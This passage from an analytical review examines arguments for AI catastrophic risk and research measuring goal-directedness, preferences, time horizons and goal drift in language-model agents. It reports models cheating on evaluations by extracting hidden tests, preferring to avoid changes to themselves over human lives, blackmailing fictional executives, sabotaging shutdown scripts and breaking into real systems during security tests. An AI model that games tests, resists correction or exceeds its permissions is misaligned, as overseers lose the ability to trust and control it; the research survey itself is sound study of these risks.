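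In this case, a model that is easy to redirect is dangerous. A model that pursued any goal it was given would suit an operator worried about Bostrom's argument, but it would also be ideal for a criminal. Developers who want to protect against both risks have to train a model that accepts correction from its operator but refuses some orders, and a stable tendency to refuse is something like a goal of the model's own.

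**Gradual loss of control through delegation** doesn't require an agent. Ngo notes that AI systems might gain power without aiming at it, such as when people give it to them. His example is a system that plays the stock market very well without understanding how this affects society. The same thing could happen throughout an economy. A company might let software choose its suppliers, then set its prices, then decide whom to hire. Each step saves money, and the employees who used to make those decisions leave. Some years later, nobody at the company knows how to take the decisions back, and its competitors have made the same changes.

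Carlsmith's objection is strongest here, because software of this kind wouldn't resist if people wanted their power back. The reply depends on how people and institutions behave. A company that took back its decisions while its rivals didn't might go out of business, much as Gwern argued about companies that make a person approve each step. A government could order everyone to do it at once, but only if it still had people who understood what they were taking over. The argument is therefore mainly about competition and expertise. Better agents strengthen it only because people hand over more work to software that can run unattended.

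### Which properties the arguments require

In the table, "yes" means the argument fails without the property, and "predicted" means the argument concludes that the system will have it. Every argument in the table also requires the system to have enough capability, or wide enough permissions, to do great harm.

| Argument | Planning | Large-scale goal | Persistence across sessions | Resistance to redirection | Strategic awareness | Goal of its own |
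|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: instrumental convergence | Yes | Yes | If the plan outlasts a session | Predicted | Yes | No |
| Carlsmith: power-seeking | Yes | Enough to make power worth seeking | If the plan outlasts a session | Predicted | Yes | No |
| Behaving well in training | Yes | Yes, reaching past training | Yes | Predicted, but hidden | Yes, about training at least | Yes |
| Overzealous pursuit of a task | Some | No | No | Only if people have time to react | No | No |
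| Misuse | Helpful | No, a person supplies it | No | No | No | No |
| Delegation | No | No | No | No | No | No |

None of the six arguments requires full coherence. Gallow and Tarsney model their agents as maximisers of expected utility, but Tarsney says he is sceptical that optimisation must produce such agents, and Carlsmith deliberately avoids the assumption. A system that was not fully coherent could still do what Bostrom feared if one far-reaching goal overrode its others at critical moments. Full coherence would make such a system more reliable, and so more dangerous if the goal was bad.

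The arguments from overzealous pursuit, misuse and delegation apply to an agent in the product sense. Carlsmith's argument could come to apply to such an agent if it were capable enough, used what it knew about power, and were given a large enough task. Proof that a model had no goal of its own would therefore defeat only the argument about behaving well in training, though it would weaken Bostrom's and Carlsmith's arguments, because people could try to withdraw an assigned goal before the agent gained enough power to stop them.

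## Measuring whether a language model pursues a goal

Several arguments for catastrophic risk assume that an AI system pursues a goal. Researchers have tried to measure goal pursuit with formulas, toy games and probes of a model's internal state. So far they have learned much more about goals that people assign to a model than about goals it might have of its own.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

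The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) based a measure on this idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They assume that a system is trying to bring about a certain outcome, calculate how well this assumption predicts its choices, and compare the result with random guessing.

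A system may pursue a goal badly, so the prediction has to allow for different levels of skill. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues use the prediction that succeeds that often and is otherwise as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing else about the system. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, and they call their score maximum entropy goal-directedness.) For a single choice, the prediction gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where "value" is how well the option serves the supposed goal and β represents skill. If β is 0, the prediction is a random guess. With n options,

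score = average of [ln q − ln(1/n)], for whichever β makes this highest,

where q is the probability that the prediction gave to the option the system actually picked.

Suppose a system chooses among four options, a target worth 1 and three others worth 0. It picks the target 90 percent of the time and splits the other 10 percent evenly among the rest.

1. The best β is ln 27, or about 3.3. This gives the target a weight of 27 and each other option a weight of 1, so the predicted probabilities are 27/30, or 90 percent, for the target and 1/30 for each of the others.
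2. The average of ln q is 0.9 × ln(0.9) + 0.1 × ln(1/30), or about −0.435.
3. For a random guess, ln(1/4) is about −1.386.
4. The score is −0.435 + 1.386, or about 0.95 nats. (A nat is the unit of information when one uses natural logarithms.)

A system that always picked the target would get the maximum score, ln 4, or about 1.39. A score of 0.95 means that a prediction based on the goal gives a typical choice about 2.6 times the probability that a random guess would. Scores add up across choices, so ten like this one would give 9.5 nats, or a factor of more than 13,000. A long task can therefore produce a high score even if the goal predicts each choice only weakly.

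The score is 0 for a system that chooses at random or can't affect the outcome. A mouse that always runs away from a piece of cheese scores as high as one that always runs toward it, since neither pattern is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give avoidance a negative score.

They tried the measure on a small grid where an agent had to reach a target square without falling off a cliff. An agent that played optimally scored 37.8 when the target was one square, but only 16.8 when they widened it to three. More ways of moving would then succeed, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at anything. They also had an algorithm search for the goal that best explained the agent's moves. It found that the agent had been heading for the nearest target squares, and the score for this narrower goal stayed above 30.

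The score depends heavily on which outcome is chosen. If the outcome is the system's own actions, any system that never varies its behaviour gets the maximum score, which is the light-switch problem again. MacDermott and colleagues therefore score systems on what happens in the world, and say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would be uninformative. In an ordinary session, the coding agent that fixed auth.ts would score about the same for passing tests as for working logins.

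The measure also can't distinguish a final goal from an instrumental one in some cases. If an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it will score at least as high for tomorrow's outcomes as for next week's. Testers therefore don't have to wait a week, but they can't tell from the score whether the agent cares about tomorrow's outcomes for their own sake.

MacDermott and colleagues did not test their method on language models. The method requires trying many alternative ways of behaving in the same environment, which is easy on a 40-square grid but may be impossible for an agent that can type any command into a computer.

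### Comparing results with abilities

A mouse with a poor sense of smell would score badly on the maximum-entropy measure however much it wanted the cheese. Tom Everitt, who had worked on that measure, led a later study that tries to separate effort from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

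(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

For example, suppose that random stacking gives towers of 15 cm on average, and that a model is able to build towers of 17 cm but builds towers of 16.5 cm. The model scores 1.5/2, or 0.75. A less able model still scores 1 if it builds towers as tall as it can.

The tasks involved three to five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10 percent. One reading of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, and an average of nine readings by about 0.3 cm. Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model could measure with a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how tall its towers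 would be if it always measured that well.

In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it had to build those towers while 20 percent of its actions went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with the noisy measurements.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in March and April 2025. Most fell short of what their abilities allowed, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to performing as well as they could. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead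 without them, building worse towers than it could have.

Longer conversations didn't explain most of this drop, because the Gemini models usually did better when the experimenters walked them through the same steps in a single conversation. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter hurt a little. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the score seems to reflect something about the model and not just the task.

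These results are a poor guide to today's agents. The models are old, they had no scaffold beyond the game, and every task used blocks. Everitt and colleagues had to leave out reasoning models because they kept making up the game's replies.

A low score also has more than one explanation. The model may make little effort, or its training may have taught it to keep answers short and finish quickly, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Such a habit would compete with the assigned goal, so the low score could be weak evidence that the model has a goal of its own, though keeping answers short is very different from planning to take over.

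### Looking inside the model

A model that takes a wrong turn might be ignoring its goal, or pursuing it while mistaken about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these cases by examining the model's internal state as well as its moves.

The experiment used only GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from no obstacles to a full maze. On the smallest grids, 97.3 percent of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7 percent on the largest. Turning the map on its side, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't simply following a fixed pattern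 such as "go right, then down".

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were toward the key. In a third maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71.4 percent against 75.5 percent).

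They suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games, and that the instruction didn't fully suppress this. If so, training made the model tend to seek keys even when no prompt told it to. It would be an overstatement to call this tendency a goal. To test whether it is one, researchers could put an obstacle in front of the useless key and see whether the model goes around it.

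Arghal and colleagues trained probes to recover the model's internal representation of the map. A probe is a small separate program that learns to extract information from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. The best probe recovered the contents of about 70 percent of squares. It was good at finding the rough positions of the agent and the goal, but much worse at finding walls. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the recovered map. Many of its errors might therefore come from an inaccurate representation of the map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But some of these moves probably fit the recovered map by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them are equally good.

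The probes also found signs of a plan. After the model had reasoned in text, a probe correctly predicted its next move 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Before the reasoning, a probe correctly predicted all of the first five moves 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing.

A probe may recover information that the model never uses. To check, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those it produced for a map with the agent or the goal in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they did it at every layer at once, so they haven't shown that the particular activations they read cause the behaviour. They also gave the model a complete view of a small world, partly because language models did badly with a partial view, which is nearly always what an agent on a company's network has.

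### Does the answer depend on the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The main reason is that we can describe any goal in many ways. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, anything yellow, or an end to its hunger. Somebody has to choose one description before calculating a score, and the score depends on that choice.

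Working out what an agent wants is harder when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one may walk away as a bluff. To work out what that mouse wants, we need to know what it thinks the other mouse thinks, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This matters for products because companies increasingly run many agents together.

Some of their technical examples are weaker. In one, they replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse falls into whichever way it goes, and worry that random movement would look like perfect pursuit of the black hole. But if every choice leads to the same outcome, the maximum-entropy score is 0, which is correct because the mouse's behaviour gives no evidence about whether it is pursuing the black hole.

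Rajcic and Søgaard also question whether a model's goals can be detected from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained probes to identify the task from a network's parameters. The probes did no better than chance. This suggests that raw parameters aren't a reliable guide to a network's goal, since different networks can do the same task in different ways. This is less of a problem for Arghal and colleagues, who recovered useful information from the activations of a single model while it worked.

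They accept that such scores may still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings, and they recommend watching agents in realistic simulations for signs such as persistence. MacDermott and colleagues had already cautioned, similarly, that their score measures the evidence a chosen set of outcomes provides, so a low score may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong outcomes.

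So the critique counts against claims that a model simply has a certain amount of goal-directedness. It doesn't rule out a more limited claim, such as "in these sessions, the agent's commands were much easier to predict by assuming it wanted the tests to pass than by assuming it chose at random". Anyone who uses the same outcomes and options should get the same number. Assessing risk also often doesn't require settling exactly what the agent wants. If an agent keeps disabling a monitor, its operator has a problem whether the agent wants privacy or merely speed.

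### Telling an assigned goal from the model's own

A high score for an assigned goal is no evidence that a system has a goal of its own. Everitt and colleagues say that they tested only the goal in the prompt, and the main scores in the grid study also cover only that kind of goal. An example with the maximum-entropy formula shows why a single prompt isn't enough.

Imagine two systems that choose among options A, B, C and D. The first picks whichever option the prompt names 90 percent of the time. The second picks D 90 percent of the time whatever the prompt says. Both split their remaining choices evenly. If the only prompt we try is "choose D", the two systems behave identically and both score 0.95 for pursuing D. If we use four prompts equally often, each naming a different option, the scores separate completely:

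| System | Score for D, prompt names D | Score for D, all four prompts | Score for the named option, all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Prefers D | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The first system gets 0 in the middle column because it picks D a quarter of the time overall, the same rate as random choice.

Real models will be less tidy. The model in the grid world mostly followed its prompt but also drifted toward keys, so a tester would expect a high score for the assigned goal and a low but positive one for something else. A useful test would therefore measure both, and the same approach would work on a coding agent. Suppose we suspect that training has made a model want tests to pass, whatever its user wants:

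1. Ask it to fix a bug so that a failing test passes. Nearly any competent agent will do this, so the result says nothing about the suspicion.
2. Ask it to write a test that fails, in order to demonstrate a known bug, and to leave the bug alone. Programmers often want this. A model that wanted passing tests might fix the bug anyway, or write a test too weak to catch it.
3. Repeat the second request in different words and in different projects, because a single odd result may come from a misunderstanding.
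4. If the model keeps making tests pass, block the method it used. A mere habit should stop or fail there, while a model that is pursuing an outcome should look for another way to get it.

The fourth step matters because a habit, like a goal, can survive a change of prompt. A model may end every message politely across thousands of sessions, but nobody expects it to work around an obstacle to do so.

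A model could pass this test and still have goals of its own, because the testers would have looked for only one goal, in situations they thought of. A model might also behave differently if it recognised the test, and one that behaves well in a short session may still show goal drift in a long one. A failure would be more informative, since it would identify an outcome that the model pursued against its instructions.

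### Preferences across prompts

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer when nobody has assigned them a goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

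They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain the answers. Each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and some random variation σ(x), and

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ converts the difference into a probability. If x is worth 1, y is worth 0 and both have a σ of 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time. A good fit means that the answers hang together.

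The fit was better for larger models. The largest models showed circular preferences, the kind that make a money pump possible, in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they were measured to value most more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have already emerged in these models.

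Some of the values were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed. Such a preference could lead a system to resist retraining, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models do so. More reassuringly, larger models also gave lower rankings to outcomes involving coercive power.

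The forced choice limits what researchers can learn about coherence. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album would still have to answer "A" or "B", so the format tends to hide preferential gaps. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive and consistent answers as a sign of completeness, but a model could answer consistently because its training text usually ranks one option above the other.

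Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that the original checks changed only superficial features of the prompt, such as its language, its capitalisation or the labels on the options. They tested five models on choices involving 50 outcomes. The models made these choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or without a writing task.

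The overall ranking hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. But about 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The exchange rates also varied a lot, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in no regions in the other three settings.

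Both papers may be right about different things. A correlation of 0.96 is good evidence of something stable, but much of that stability comes from comparisons that nearly everybody would answer the same way, such as saving a life over receiving money, or receiving money over owing it. The judgements that matter most for safety, about human lives and an AI's own survival, were among the less stable ones. But a model writing a Reddit post may be giving the answer it predicts a Reddit user would give. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user wants. If the second explanation is correct, the variation is better evidence about the model's obedience than about its values.

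*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) offers a way to combine the two results. It proposes that a model has a core of values from training, but that what it expresses also depends on the situation and on how it reasons. It therefore recommends that researchers study a model as they would a varied population rather than as one person. This theory fits the evidence, but it will fit almost any evidence until someone specifies how much the situation and the reasoning each contribute.

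Even a perfectly stable preference might not lead to action. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models outcomes they had ranked highly in return for good work on tasks such as essays, translations and grant proposals. A panel of other models judged the work without knowing what the writer had been offered. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model elsewhere. A model might also fail to respond because it was already doing its best, or because it didn't believe the offer. The first explanation is questionable, since Everitt and colleagues found models doing less than their best on much simpler tasks. The second is harder to dismiss, because an offer to save a thousand lives in return for a well-written essay is not believable.

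An experiment could avoid the problem of belief by letting the model bring about its preferred outcome itself. For example, an agent sorting a charity's files might find a draft budget that it is allowed to edit and that divides money between two causes it has already ranked. The experimenters would vary the assigned task and record whether the agent moved money toward the cause it preferred. If it did so under many unrelated instructions, and found another way to move the money when they locked the file, its stated preference would look much closer to a goal of its own.

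## What happens to a goal as tasks get longer

An agent on a long task has many chances to go off course. It may misread an error message, run into a problem the prompt didn't mention, or lose early instructions to compaction. Agents still complete much longer tasks than they did in early 2025. If Soares is right that skill at long tasks comes with wanting, agents should also have become more goal-directed.

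### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do a task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable times for a task, an expert may estimate how long it would take.
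2. A model attempts every task several times in a scaffold, and software grades each attempt as a pass or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human working time.

In a post about its statistics, METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should succeed four times in five at tasks of about 1.2 hours.

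The horizon describes how hard a task is. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for 12 hours. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

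### From 60 minutes to more than 16 hours

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

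The first three rows come from the table METR (2026) published in January. In those figures, the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. On 3 March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made every curve slightly too shallow and so raised the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent models' figures by up to 20 percent, so Opus 4.5's 320 minutes might be as low as 256.

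The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. She doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks. In January only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. None takes more than 30 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

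Horizons are much shorter at 80 percent success than at 50 percent. Opus 4.6's was a little over an hour, and the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's at about 4 hours. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so they aren't independent. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it hadn't, the curve became steeper. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

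METR (2026) reports that in its June evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same simple scaffold. In one task, the model planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours if METR discards those attempts. METR considers none of these figures robust.

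A model that cheats by finding hidden tests is persistent, but it is pursuing a passing grade rather than the work the task describes. Training may have given it a preference for passing grades, or it may have interpreted the grade as what the user wanted. METR cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

METR's newest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A model could keep track of that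 goal for the whole session and still fail because it lacked judgement.

Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

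### Competence at assigned tasks

A time horizon measures competence at assigned tasks, not whether a goal outlasts the task. Each attempt begins with an instruction and ends with a grade, and METR doesn't check what the model would have done next. In its notes on the method's limitations, METR (2026) says that no task involves a conversation with a person over several turns. This means nobody withdraws the goal partway through. Two agents could therefore get the same time horizon even if one would drop the task when asked and the other would ignore the request.

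Even as a measure of competence, the horizon has limits. METR's tasks are self-contained and have exact criteria for success, whereas real work often depends on knowledge that only the people involved have. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own two- to four-hour research tasks rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents handle real tasks of about 16 minutes with 80 percent success, and Google's agents handle tasks of about 9 minutes. His figure for OpenAI allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, so it is less severe than the company's own.

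METR's longer tasks contain the kind of unforeseen obstacle Soares had in mind, so success at them is reasonable evidence that a model keeps returning to an assigned goal throughout a session. That behaviour counts as "wanting" in Soares's weakest behavioural sense. Researchers have to test the model under pressure to learn how firmly it holds the goal.

### Drift during a run

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested for goal drift in two ways in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. In some runs, the environment presented the agent with goals that competed with the one in its instructions. In others, the agent first pursued a different goal as a means to an end, then had to return to the original one. The researchers measured how far the agent had departed from its assigned goal by comparing its choices with a neutral baseline.

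Every agent drifted more in long runs that required it to adapt, and when the experimenters added adversarial pressure. There were also large differences between more and less capable agents. The steadiest, a scaffolded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

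Arike and colleagues found evidence that drift comes partly from models' tendency to continue patterns already in the conversation, which grows stronger as the conversation gets longer. For example, after making fifty purchases for one purpose, a model may make another simply because it made the previous fifty.

An agent can therefore keep pursuing an instrumental goal after that goal has stopped serving its purpose. If somebody has told the agent to go back to its original goal, this would look like resistance to redirection. But if the cause is text in the conversation, the tendency should disappear in a new session. Anyone who tests whether an agent accepts a new goal halfway through a job should run the test early in some conversations and late in others, to avoid mistaking an effect of transcript length for a general trait of the model.

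A follow-up with the same code, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), found that newer models mostly held to their goal under direct pressure. But they often drifted when the experimenters gave them a conversation in which a weaker agent had already drifted. This is a problem for companies that pass jobs from one model to another, because replacing a drifting agent with a better one may not help if the new one reads the same transcript.

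In Vending-Bench, a longer test that Backlund and Petersson introduced in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. According to the summary in *Inherited Goal Drift*, even capable models could fail catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Some agents misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and never recovered.

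These failures didn't cluster around the point where the context window filled up, so a shortage of memory probably wasn't the main cause. Models have improved a lot since then, so the original runs are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail now. They do show that a run can go badly wrong without the agent adopting a rival goal, for example when it forgets what it has ordered for the shop.

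### Consistent and inconsistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks whether models' mistakes look like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like accidents. The answer depends on what happens when a model does the same task repeatedly. *Bias* is how far its average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The two add up:

error = bias² + variance.

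Suppose an agent running a vending machine should order 10 boxes of crisps, and we let three agents place the order four times each.

| Agent | Orders | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| B | 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| C | 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

Agents A and B are equally wrong overall, but only A behaves as though it wanted a particular number of boxes, 13. The paper calls the last column error-incoherence.

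Its clearest finding is that the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more of their error came from variance, even among tasks of similar difficulty. Larger models tended to make more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy tasks, but less consistent errors in several harder settings. In a synthetic environment, variance came to dominate the error as models grew. The paper concludes that failures of capable AI may often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

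This seems to count against the expectation that models become more unified as they reason for longer, but one reason for caution is that error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, which can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose an old model has a bias² of 16 and a variance of 4, and its successor has 1 and 3. The share rises from 20 percent to 75 percent, so the successor counts as much less coherent, even though its variance is lower and its total error has fallen from 20 to 4.

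Consistent errors also don't have to come from a goal. Agent A might order 13 boxes because it misread the size of a box. An agent with a firm goal may still vary its methods, as two runs of the auth.ts job might, so comparing its steps instead of its results would make it seem less consistent than it is.

The biggest gap for the risk arguments is that most test questions give a model no opportunity to gain anything. For example, a goal that affected a model's behavior only when it could get more permissions would hardly show up in a multiple-choice exam. The study is useful evidence about how models fail at the tasks people give them, but much weaker evidence about what they would do with an opportunity outside those tasks.

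### Three explanations for longer horizons

An agent's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, can double without any change in how stable its goal is. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake that causes the task to fail. It has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. If it learns to repair half of these mistakes, the chance of failure at each step falls to 0.5 percent, and it has an even chance of finishing a 138-step task.

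The same doubling would follow if the agent had been losing sight of its goal at 1 percent of steps and now did so half as often, or if a better scaffold caught half of the mistakes. METR's series doesn't show which of these happened, but some other findings help.

Changes in the **scaffold** probably explain little of the growth on METR's own suite. When METR moved to new evaluation software in January, it ran three models on the same tasks under both systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes under the old software and 57 under the new, and the OpenAI model o3's went from 116 to 119. These differences are much smaller than the increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. But an earlier comparison on the original tasks found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better under the old software, so the set-up can matter somewhat.

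Commercial scaffolds may do more. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance probably comes from tools such as code interpreters, software that verifies results, and harnesses. METR's comparison doesn't refute this, because both systems it compared gave the model tools. It also provides little evidence about memory that lasts between sessions.

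The original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with improvements in reasoning and tool use. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly observed that agents often had more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

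Recovery and steadiness are different abilities, but they overlap, since an agent can't repair a mistake sensibly unless it still knows what it is trying to do. An agent could keep its goal and still be unable to find the bug, or it could be excellent at finding bugs but lose track of which one it was asked to fix.

The best evidence that a steadier goal lets agents complete longer tasks is that drift varies so much between more and less capable agents, and that newer models resist direct pressure better. But several findings suggest that agents usually fail for reasons other than losing the goal. METR found that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because models see poorly. If steadiness were the main limit, the same model should do about equally well on both kinds of task.

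METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours also point to missing skills. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If it had mostly been losing its goal at random, it would probably have failed sometimes on nearly all of them. Success rates in OpenAI's own figures also vary with the type of work. Its agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those writing code for the systems that run its models. The two kinds of task may have differed in length, so the comparison is only suggestive.

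Experimenters could separate the explanations more directly by changing one thing at a time:

- Repeat the assigned goal in every request to the model. If horizons get much longer, agents had been losing sight of it.
- Plant an error in the agent's work halfway through, and compare how often older and newer models find and repair it.
- Put an older model in the newest scaffold, with the newest memory tools, and measure how much of the gap closes.

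On present evidence, skill at long tasks and the pursuit of assigned goals seem to grow together, though much of the growth probably comes from better skills and better recovery from mistakes. Christiano never disputed that part of Soares's claim. They disagree about whether such agents also become harder to redirect, which neither the horizon measurements nor the bias and variance study tests. The drift experiments come closer, because they require an agent to give up one goal and return to another. In those experiments, the more capable agents were generally better at keeping to their instructions.

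GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason not to rely too much on that result. The model is highly capable, but it broke the rules of its tasks unusually often. A model can pursue a task for hundreds of steps while ignoring the task's limits, and a test that checks only whether the agent still pursues its assigned goal would give it a perfect score for steadiness.

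## What agents have done beyond their instructions

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests was mild compared with what agents did elsewhere in 2026. During security tests that year, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations. A year earlier, researchers had found models blackmailing fictional executives and sabotaging shutdown scripts. People often cite these cases together as signs that AI wants things, but they are of three different kinds:

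- **An assigned task pursued past its permissions.** The agent does what somebody asked, by means that nobody allowed.
- **Action against an instruction, to protect a goal.** Somebody tells the agent to accept being stopped or replaced, and it tries to prevent this.
- **A goal that persists across unrelated sessions.** The agent steers toward the same outcome even when its prompt has nothing to do with that outcome.

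The difference matters because an overzealous agent can do harm just by overstepping its permissions, whereas the argument about behaving well in training applies only to agents with a goal that lasts beyond the session.

### The attack on Hugging Face

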